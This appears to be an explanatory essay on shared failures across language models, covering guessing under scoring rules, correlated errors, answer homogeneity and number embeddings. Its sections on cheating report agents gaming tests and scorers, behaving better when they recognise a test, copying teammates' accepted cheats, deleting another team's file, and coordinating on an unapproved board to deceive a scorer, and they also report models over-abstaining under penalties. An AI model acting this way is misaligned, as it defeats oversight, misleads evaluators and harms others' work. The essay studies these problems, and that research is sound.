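The rows for the two-way rule are the most useful evidence about the cause, because that rule is the suspected cause. It removed nearly all of both models' initial abstentions, and Llama's correct answers rose by 4.6 points while its wrong answers rose by 10.2. The three-way rule is less informative because it might reduce guessing whatever the cause, just as training on stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail whatever its origin.

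In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the size of the penalty across training runs that were otherwise almost identical. They trained a small Qwen model on puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie, and told it that it could answer "I don't know". Without a penalty, the model hardly ever abstained and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5 points, it got less than 2 per cent wrong, and abstained on 5 to 10 per cent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

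This roughly matches the arithmetic, since answering is worthwhile only above 50 per cent confidence with a penalty of 1, and above about 95 per cent with a penalty of 20. A larger Qwen model showed a similar but weaker pattern on competition mathematics. A penalty of 10 reduced its wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent, but it abstained on 34 per cent of the problems.

Models trained with error penalties may abstain more than the scoring rule justifies. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that these penalties could stop models from answering questions they could still solve, within ten training steps. Once a model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn 0, so the model has no difference in reward to learn from. The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10 came close to this, abstaining on 97 per cent of easy puzzles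 at one point before its abstention rate fell to 10 per cent.

A model can learn to abstain more often with only a modest loss of correct answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a Qwen model that rarely abstained until the researchers changed its reward. After the change, it abstained on 55.2 per cent of the questions in one test and 27.5 per cent in another, while its accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent of its earlier level.

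Simply telling a model about the penalty has little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time and got more than 10 per cent of the questions wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model that always answers and is right 90 per cent of the time would score 0.9 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.1 points per question, while abstaining would score 0.

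The habit appeared in models of different families and sizes. Training under two-way scoring may have made guessing automatic, or the models may be poor judges of their own confidence. Either would be a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in each benchmark question so that one model can adapt to any penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on varying penalties, it adapted in the right direction but only weakly.

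All the models in these training experiments were small and open. The results show that a common scoring rule is enough to make models guess more, but companies seldom disclose whether they give any credit for abstaining.

### How often models cheat

A model can also earn a high score without doing its assigned task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines this failure, called reward hacking, as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Sometimes the scoring rule measures the wrong thing, so a program that passes a few weak tests gets full marks even though it does not work in general. Sometimes the task environment has a gap, such as an answer file the developers forgot to remove. In both cases, the model is rewarded for cheating if nobody notices.

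In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models, each tested as an agent in 25 scenarios. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
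| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences may be due to chance. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent. The gap between the table's top three models and its bottom two is far too large to be due to chance.

The average also combines several kinds of misconduct, including tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, warns against pooling different mechanisms into one rate. Training that rewarded one kind of misconduct may not have rewarded the others.

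### What the differences between models can show

The two Google models are 54.8 points apart, more than the 50.1 points between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. Anthropic's models also differ, with Claude Opus 5 at 14.1 per cent. Features the two Google models share, which may include much of their training text and the company's general approach to safety, can't explain the gap between them. Counting Google once, as a company whose models cheat, would hide one of the most informative comparisons in the table.

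The cause must be something that differs between the two models. They belong to different generations and may have had different reinforcement learning tasks, different efforts to close loopholes, or different amounts of training against cheating. Google keeps these details private, so outsiders can't separate their effects.

A low rate of cheating is just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI may have used rewards that were difficult to exploit, or its models may have learned to cheat and then unlearned it during later training.

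A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the first line of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. This was a quick study of one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. On peralice's broader benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although the two models tied in Gray Swan's tests.

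The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated at least sometimes (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute did not prompt any of them to cheat, and it treats its detected rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. The result is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds, because a model needed to cheat only once to count and there was no comparison group of models that had never trained on exploitable tasks.

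### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

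The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a different problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. Training may have made the models ready to copy, but it can't explain the difference between agents that saw a cheat and those that did not.

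Galton's problem arises here too, but over hours. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. According to Faisal, they were looking for ways to deceive a cybersecurity benchmark's automatic scorer. If many of them then used the same trick, counting each one as an independent origin would be a mistake.

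### Training models on exploitable rewards

A comparison of two closely related models gives some evidence that reinforcement learning promotes cheating. In tests from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. This single comparison is imperfect because the released V3 had been through fine-tuning that R1-Zero lacked. *EvalSafetyGap* calls the result suggestive and specific to one model family.

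*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) used a more controlled design. The researchers trained some models on mathematics and programming tasks without loopholes, and others on the same tasks with a loophole added. They counted a response as a cheat if it earned the reward only while the loophole existed. In one version, the loophole was a hint in the prompt that gave away the answer, so they replaced it with a wrong hint and checked whether the model failed.

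The two groups differed in whether the reward was exploitable, so the cheating can be attributed to the loophole. The design can't show how often a loophole leads to cheating, because the researchers continued each run until the model outscored the one trained without a loophole. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) also reports that, on two data sets, models' training scores diverged from their accuracy on a separate test as they learned to exploit loopholes, a typical sign of the process. Loopholes can also arise without a bug, for example in true-or-false questions, where a model can often earn the reward with faulty reasoning.

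*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) investigates which cheats a model will discover. In 36 main runs, the only reward was the verdict of an AI judge that sometimes accepted wrong answers. Each run had 300 training steps, with eight attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or 76,800 attempts in all. After every ten steps, the researchers collected 200 answers to separate problems and counted the wrong ones that followed a known pattern of exploitation and that the judge accepted. They measured cheating as the rise in this count from the start of the run, to exclude the judge's ordinary mistakes.

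In another run, the model had no head start with the exploit and produced it only five times in 76,800 attempts. It never came to rely on the exploit, even with a judge the researchers included as a positive control. A reward can't spread a behaviour that the model almost never tries, as the covariance theorem implies for sycophancy. Two companies could therefore use equally exploitable rewards and get different rates of cheating because their starting models tried different things.

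### Why changing the reward is better evidence than counting companies

Even five independent cases are weak evidence of selection when the null expectation is high, as the calculation for flattery showed. The null expectation is probably high for guessing, because Kalai and colleagues expect base models to produce falsehoods before anyone rewards a guess.

An experiment that changes the reward doesn't require knowing the null expectation. Two copies of Llama start with the same weights, so they share training text, architecture and anything the model copied from other assistants. None of these can explain why one copy abstained on no questions and the other on almost half. Chance could still explain part of the difference, but repeated runs can measure how much, and the other Qwen and Llama results differ in the same direction. The experiment also creates the comparison group that a survey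 of commercial assistants lacks, as Endler's experiment did for guppies.

Showing that the same reward caused the failure in a company's product requires further evidence. A company could test this by repeating the training twice from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, once with the original rewards and once with the loopholes closed and a neutral score for "I don't know". If several companies did this and published all the failure rates, outsiders could count how often the reward made a difference instead of how often a model failed.

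## The same answers from different models

Unlike the training experiments, surveys of finished assistants need a baseline for how similar models would be even if companies hadn't rewarded the similarity. Similarities that no company had an obvious reason to reward can help set that baseline. For example, models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer on a multiple-choice test, and nearly all of them name the oak when asked to name a tree. The more alike models are in such ways, the weaker a shared failure is as evidence of what the companies rewarded.

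### How much convergence chance produces

In simulations that Losos cited, lineages that changed at random often converged. Stayton's *Is convergence surprising?* compared the convergence in such simulations with that in a set of real lizard skulls, including those of plant-eating lizards thought to have converged, and found that random drift could produce as much convergence as the real data showed. A diet of plants may still have shaped the plant-eaters' skulls, but the amount of convergence is not evidence that it did.

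As with the anoles, any large group will contain some lookalikes by chance. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, point out that measuring more traits also makes some matches more likely. A researcher who tests hundreds of language models for twenty bad habits will probably find a few that several companies' models share, regardless of what the companies rewarded in training.

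Stayton's later review, *What does convergent evolution mean?* (2015), warns that biologists use the word "convergence" in two ways. Some mean only a pattern of similarity, while others mean similarity caused by a particular process. Readers who overlook this may take a long list of examples as proof of the process. Without a null model, the list does not even show that the similarity exceeds what chance would produce.

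### When both models are wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. They compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right.

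Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and models choosing at random would agree 12.7 per cent of the time. The actual average rates of agreement were 60 per cent on HELM and 42 per cent on Hugging Face. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance.

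How strongly shared mistakes suggest copying depends on the baseline, which is how often models make the same mistake without copying. Suppose, for illustration, that if one company had trained its model on another's answers, the two models would give the same wrong answer on 80 per cent of the questions that both get wrong. If they match on all ten such questions, the likelihood ratio in favour of copying is (0.8 / 0.333)¹⁰, or about 6,300 to 1, when the baseline is random choice. When the baseline is the 60 per cent that is typical on HELM, the ratio is (0.8 / 0.6)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1.

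Some pairs of models agree more often than even the higher baseline can explain. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, a model from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of these (99.87 per cent). Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models. A shared base model or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records seems more likely than similar training text, which could hardly produce such a close match.

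To find out which pairs agree most, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a pair's rate of agreement from what the two models have in common. For HELM, the formula is

agreement = 0.602 + 0.022 × (same company) + 0.055a₁ + 0.054a₂ + 0.026a₁a₂

where "same company" is 1 for two models from one company and 0 for any other pair. The models' accuracies, a₁ and a₂, are in standard deviations above or below the average. The table gives the predicted rates of agreement for two models from different companies. On Hugging Face, the two models also have different architectures.

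| Accuracy of both models | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 52% | 39% |
| Average | 60% | 40% |
| One standard deviation above average | 74% | 45% |

A shared company adds 2 points on HELM, compared with the 22 points between the top and bottom rows. On Hugging Face, a shared company adds 7 points and a shared architecture adds 8, both more than the difference accuracy makes in the table. The HELM formula leaves out architecture because companies often keep it secret, so some of the apparent effect of accuracy on HELM may come from shared architecture.

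Accurate models may give the same wrong answers more often because they learned the same misconceptions. But they also make fewer errors, so faulty questions make up a larger share of the errors they do make. Suppose that no models share any misconceptions, but 20 of the 1,000 questions in a test have a misprinted answer key, so all competent models give the same "wrong" answer to them. If two weak models also miss the same 300 other questions and match by luck on 100 of them, they agree on 120 of 320 errors, or 38 per cent. If two strong models miss only 20 of the others and match on about 7, they agree on 27 of 40, or about 67 per cent.

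An error in a human rating can have the same effect as a misprinted answer key. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs fitted various job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these differences was about 0.65. But if the human rating was wrong, both differences contain the same error. Even if the two models' errors were independent, and as large as the human's, the differences would have a correlation of 0.5.

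Models can also agree because they are right about the same things. In a simulation, 20 firms each chose a model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of the applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have left out 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰). Random rankings are a poor comparison because 20 careful recruiters would also turn down many of the same people.

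Shared mistakes can also hide failures from researchers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, models weaker than that one scored too high, because any mistake they shared with it counted as correct. An AI judge might likewise overlook forms of sycophancy that it shares with the model under test, especially when both come from the same family, as in Keough's study of Gemini.

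### Tempting options and faulty questions

Random choice is too low a baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If a question asks for the area of a triangle and one option is the base times the height, many people who get it wrong will choose that option without copying from anyone.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this. They had 38 models answer the questions in ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate h, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If the two models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, then among the cases where at least one of them is wrong, both should give the same wrong answer at the rate

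expected = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

The corrected score is the excess over this rate, as a share of the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose each model is wrong 40 per cent of the time and the observed rate is 0.25. If h is one third, the expected rate is 0.083 and κ is 0.18. If the wrong options are so uneven that h is 0.6, the expected rate rises to 0.15 and κ falls to 0.12.

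In the real data, agreement stayed above this stricter baseline. The average κ was about 0.14 both for the pairs of models whose answers to open-ended prompts were most similar in meaning and for the pairs whose answers were least similar.

This baseline can be too high. If all 38 models learned the same misconception from the web, the 36 models outside the pair would choose it too, and the formula would count it as a feature of the question. A comparison with people who took the same tests would help to distinguish shared misconceptions from features of the questions. The baseline can also be too low, because p₁ and p₂ are averages over many questions. If half the questions were impossible and half were trivial, two models would always be wrong together, but the formula would predict this in only a third of the cases where either was wrong. Some of the remaining excess may therefore arise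 only because the same questions are hard for different models.

Another of Tieman and Markou's results is hard to explain by the questions alone. They compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. If a program can store two answers together in much less space than separately, the answers share patterns of text. After they adjusted for how often each character occurs, the pairs of models that shared the most patterns had an average κ of 0.167 on the benchmarks, compared with 0.086 for those that shared the fewest. The relation had the same direction on all ten benchmarks after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. A badly written question should mislead equally capable models whether or not they write alike, so this result suggests that something in the models' histories contributes to their shared mistakes. It can't show whether that is common text or copying.

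*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined shared mistakes on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions, then shuffled the models' wrong answers among the questions to estimate how often a pair would match just because of their preferences for certain letters.

| Claude model | Questions it and GPT-4.1 both missed | Same wrong answer | Expected from shuffling |
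|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The excess for Opus could easily be due to chance, but the other two are hard to attribute to chance. The models usually gave the same wrong answer when Ding repeated the question, so these were not hesitant guesses.

Faulty questions probably explain some of the shared mistakes. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and on one of these they all chose D when the official answer was B. Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or marked with the wrong answer. Because there were so few shared mistakes, even a few faulty questions could change the match rate a lot. If five of the ten matches between GPT-4.1 and Haiku came from faulty questions, the rate without those questions would be 50 per cent instead of 67.

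A preference for certain letters can also make models look as if they lack the same knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Each model answered 500 questions four times, with the options in different positions. After allowing for the models' overall skill, Ali found that the largest group followed the letter of the correct answer. If the models had lacked the same knowledge, the same questions should have stayed together wherever the options moved.

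Much of this came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 per cent of the time when the options were in their original order. Ali then counted an answer as correct only if the model was right in all four positions. A model that guesses with fixed letter preferences has at most a (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, chance of passing this test. The remaining pattern was barely significant, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of closely related models, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

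Ali studied which questions models miss, not which wrong options they choose, so these results don't overturn those of Kim and colleagues. But they show that a few unusual or closely related models can produce a pattern that seems to hold across all 24. Larger models are also sensitive to the order of the options. When Ding rearranged them, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer kept the same content on only 56 per cent of the questions.

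### Similar answers to open questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users. Unlike in a multiple-choice test, the models could write whatever they liked. The researchers gave each model every request 50 times. As in *LLM DNA*, a program encoded the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers. The researchers then scored how similar the lists were, where a score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Answers to unrelated requests usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

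When two different models answered the same request, their answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open but mention shared data and training on other models' outputs as possibilities.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) objects that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to one request will share a topic and some vocabulary even if their ideas differ. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that the figure for unrelated requests is not a matched baseline.

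Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as one that describes time as a river and another that describes it as a thief. Their median similarity was between 0.70 and 0.72. Jiang and colleagues had treated a similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20 per cent of the pairs with different ideas passed that threshold when an AI model judged which ideas were different, and 32 per cent did when a program grouped similar answers.

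Some of the effect remains after this comparison. In one of the original tests, 61.2 per cent of pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the new baseline. However, both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the ratio is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble one another. The lowest average for different models is 0.71, almost exactly the same as the new baseline.

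Another of the original measurements is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. If each model had a distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody has worked out how many writers to expect among the 50 most similar answers if 25 different writers answered the same request.

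The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 identify the comparisons in each. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. In 2,150 answers from models in the original study, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but the large majority of answers did compare time to a river.

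The example is also favourable, since answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may partly be following human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers as a baseline, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

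### One word at a time

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words, which avoided the need for similarity scores. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." By October, Parikh had expanded the census to 96 prompts, usually asked eight times each, and 105 models from more than 20 developers. Two answers match only if they are the same word, apart from minor differences in form or spelling.

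*Oak* made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, *hammer* 95 per cent for tools and *carrot* 92 per cent for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80 per cent of the answers. When Parikh asked for any word at all, 46 per cent of the answers were *serendipity*.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with those of American students, whom psychologists had asked in about 2004 to list examples of each category. Parikh used the first example on each student's list. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories.

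| Answer | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| *Oak*, for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| *Orange*, for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| *Tomato*, for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| *United States*, for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

Two answers picked at random will both be *oak* about 90 per cent of the time (0.95²) for the models and about 10 per cent of the time (0.31²) for the students. A match on *oak* is therefore almost no evidence of a special connection between two models, though it would be weak evidence of one between two people.

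The students all came from one country, and they could list several examples, while each model had to give exactly one. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would make the contrast larger. The total for the models also includes repeated answers from each one, so Parikh gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data. The most common answer then took 75 per cent of the models' votes, compared with 34 per cent of the students'.

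The models did not simply choose common words. If they had picked from the answers in the census in proportion to how often each word occurs in English, the top answer in each category would have taken 12 per cent on average, rather than 63 per cent. *Serendipity* ranked 113th by frequency in English among the 122 words that models gave when free to pick any word. General frequency is a rough test, though, because it does not measure how often people write a word when asked for an example. The students' lists are closer to that, and the models' top answer matched the students' in only 5 of the 14 categories.

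Asking for something less obvious helps only up to a point. When Parikh asked the original 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were *durian* and 34 per cent were *rambutan*. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar with metaphors. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the prompt wordings that worked best reduced the share of the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

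### Where the common answers come from

A model that has learned English well should associate trees with oaks, because people do. Qiao and colleagues proved that models must behave alike if they learn similar targets well, whether or not they share an ancestor. But a model that reproduced the distribution of the students' answers would say *oak* only about a third of the time. Accurate learning can explain why *oak* is common, but not why models give almost no other answer.

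Parikh tested checkpoints of a few open models to find out when in training they begin to favour the common answers. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the census's most common answer 23 per cent of the time. This rose to 54 per cent after SFT and 58 per cent after preference training, and was 57 per cent in the finished model. In *The Definition, Recognition, and Interpretation of Convergent Evolution*, Stayton proposed measuring convergence as the share of the distance between two lineages that is closed by later evolution. By a loosely similar measure, SFT accounts for 31 of the 34 percentage points by which OLMo moved toward the other models.

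Some of that rise occurs because the base model learns to answer at all, so Parikh also examined the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the census's favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of the categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3.1 32B still ranked the favourite first in 68 per cent of the categories, but gave it a larger share of the probability.

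Companies can therefore make their models more alike without copying one another. Suppose two base models give the same three answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so they match 38 per cent of the time. Each company's training then sharpens the probabilities, which we can represent by cubing them and rescaling them to add up to 1. The most likely answer rises to 78 per cent, and the models now match 64 per cent of the time. This resembles the stickleback case, where a shared source supplied the variant and separate events made it common. In the models, however, the change can happen without anyone preferring oaks to maples. If raters don't care which tree an assistant names, the covariance formula predicts that preference training won't change how often it names each one, and preference training did change OLMo's answers much less than SFT did.

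Post-training can also make answers more varied. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model. v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7. Pretraining text cannot explain this difference, since the two models share nearly all of it.

The evidence for copying is clearer in the rare answers. Parikh compared the models' less common choices with simulations that preserved how often each model avoided the most popular answers. The model with the most similar choices was a relative in 56 of 93 cases, compared with about 43 in the simulations. Two models that repeatedly give the same obscure answers probably share some of their history, while a common answer such as the oak can come from models with nothing else in common. Even so, when Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs separately, no pair stood out after similar adjustments. A survey of 96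 words is too short to show which model copied from which.

*Serendipity* may have spread between models through training data. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14 per cent. Later training reduced this to 2 per cent. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of these, an assistant uses an artificial random-word tool, which returns *serendipity* more often than any other word. If a language model wrote those examples, OLMo may have learned that model's most frequent choice while learning to use tools. Parikh found only a correlation, but OLMo's developers could test the explanation by replacing the word in those examples and repeating SFT.

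## Number representations that recur across architectures

Language models with quite different designs store numbers in a similar way, which may help them with arithmetic. Although this similarity isn't a failure, it is worth studying alongside the failures because researchers have trained models specifically to separate its possible causes, which they couldn't do by surveying finished models.

Many models have a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. The token for 47 is an arbitrary symbol, so nothing about it shows that 47 ends in the same digit as 57 or comes just before 48. For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated what these embeddings have in common and where the similarity comes from.

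### Spikes and remainders

The first measure is the Fourier transform, which shows how strongly a series repeats at each interval. For an interval of 2, it adds up the embeddings of the even numbers, subtracts those of the odd numbers and measures the size of the result. If even and odd numbers have similar embeddings on average, the two sums nearly cancel. For a longer interval, it weights the embeddings by waves of that length. A Fourier spike is an interval at which the result is much larger than at neighbouring intervals.

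Fu and colleagues found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in models with other architectures, and in GloVe and FastText, two older sets of word embeddings. They found the same spikes in a count of how often each number appears in the training text. The spikes in the count are probably there because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than numbers such as 51 and 203.

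Their second measure is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a number's remainder from its embedding. The remainder after division by 10, for example, is the last digit. For each possible remainder, the probe calculates a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, and it picks the remainder with the highest sum. Fu and colleagues corrected for lucky guesses much as Tieman and Markou corrected for chance matches, by expressing the probe's accuracy above chance as a percentage of the most it could be. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, which is right 10 per cent of the time for last digits, and 100 is perfect.

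They then trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM had a larger spike at 10 than the transformer, but the probe scored close to 0 on its embeddings and on the plain frequency counts. The probe scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, which means it got about 87 per cent of last digits right.

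### Why a spike is not enough

The two measures can disagree because a spike depends only on averages. If we group the numbers by their remainder after division by T, the total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers is proportional to the average squared distance between each group's average representation and the overall average. It does not depend on how widely the representations within each group are scattered, though that scatter can make the groups harder for a probe to separate.

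Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary for the probe to work but not sufficient. Without any strength at these intervals, all the groups have the same average and the probe can only guess. (They state this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. If one group sits at −1, −1 and 2 and the other at 0, 0 and 0, the averages match, but a cut-off at −0.5 sorts five of the six correctly. The result does hold for logistic regression, the method they used to fit their probes.)

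To show that a spike is not sufficient, they construct embeddings with a single entry:

position = A × (last digit) + B × (number of complete tens)

If A is 5 and B is 0.03, 47 sits at 35.12. All the numbers that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 start at 40, so a linear probe can separate the last digits perfectly. If A is still 5 but B is 50, 47 sits at 235, 48 at 240 and 57 at 285. The numbers are now in counting order, and their last digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, so it gets at most 10.9 per cent of last digits right. The spike is the same size in both cases, because the average positions of neighbouring last-digit groups are always 5 apart.

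The LSTM had the same problem in a milder form. Its embeddings did differ by last digit on average, but other, larger differences between the numbers obscured the pattern. Anyone who looked only at the spikes would have concluded that the LSTM and the transformer had learned the same thing.

### Removing information from the text

Fu and colleagues trained the transformer again on the same text, with some of the information removed or hidden, to find out which information it had learned from. The table gives the probe's scores for the last digit.

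| Change to the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| The model sees at most eight numbers together | 77.2 |
| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72.0 |
| The model never sees two numbers together | 45.0 |
| The model sees two tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers come from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number is a random draw that preserves overall frequencies | About 0 |

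The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, including the last, which removed all information about numbers except how common each one is. That information alone is therefore enough to produce the spikes. The last digit becomes readable only if a model learns which words and other numbers each number appears with.

The scores do not cleanly separate the contributions of these sources. Taking the numbers from other documents lowered the score by 56.6 points and hiding other numbers lowered it by 40.4, which together exceed the whole score. The changes also overlap, because a model given only two tokens at a time rarely gets two numbers together, and hiding other numbers also hides some of the surrounding text.

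Fu and colleagues call both levels of similarity convergent evolution. In biological terms, however, the spike is closer to a trait inherited from a common source, since it is already in the training text. The readable last digit is a better candidate for convergence, because each model had to build it from many scattered examples.

A similar explanation may apply to other concepts, such as the months of the year. In language, each month is about as closely associated with the next as any other month is with the one after it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that such regular associations produce wave-like patterns in a simple kind of word embedding. Different models could therefore come to represent months in similar ways without any developer rewarding it.

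### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

The next experiments used the same text but changed the model or the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its weights. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer designs that, like the LSTM, carry a memory forward. The scores are again for the last digit.

| Architecture | Muon optimizer | AdamW optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
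| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

All these models had nearly the same spikes. Muon gave higher scores than AdamW for two architectures and a slightly lower one for the third, so testing only the transformer would have suggested too general a rule. The gap for Mamba-2 is small enough that it may be due to chance.

The LSTM differed from the transformer in several ways, including its smaller size (101 million parameters to 189 million, excluding embeddings) and its lack of some standard components. Fu and colleagues therefore added just one of these components, residual connections, which let each layer pass its input on alongside its output. The LSTM's score for the last digit rose from about 0 to 39, and its score for telling odd from even rose to 85. This is much better evidence about the cause than the original comparison. It also shows how constraint can work,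 since the older design was trained on the same text but could not make the same use of it.

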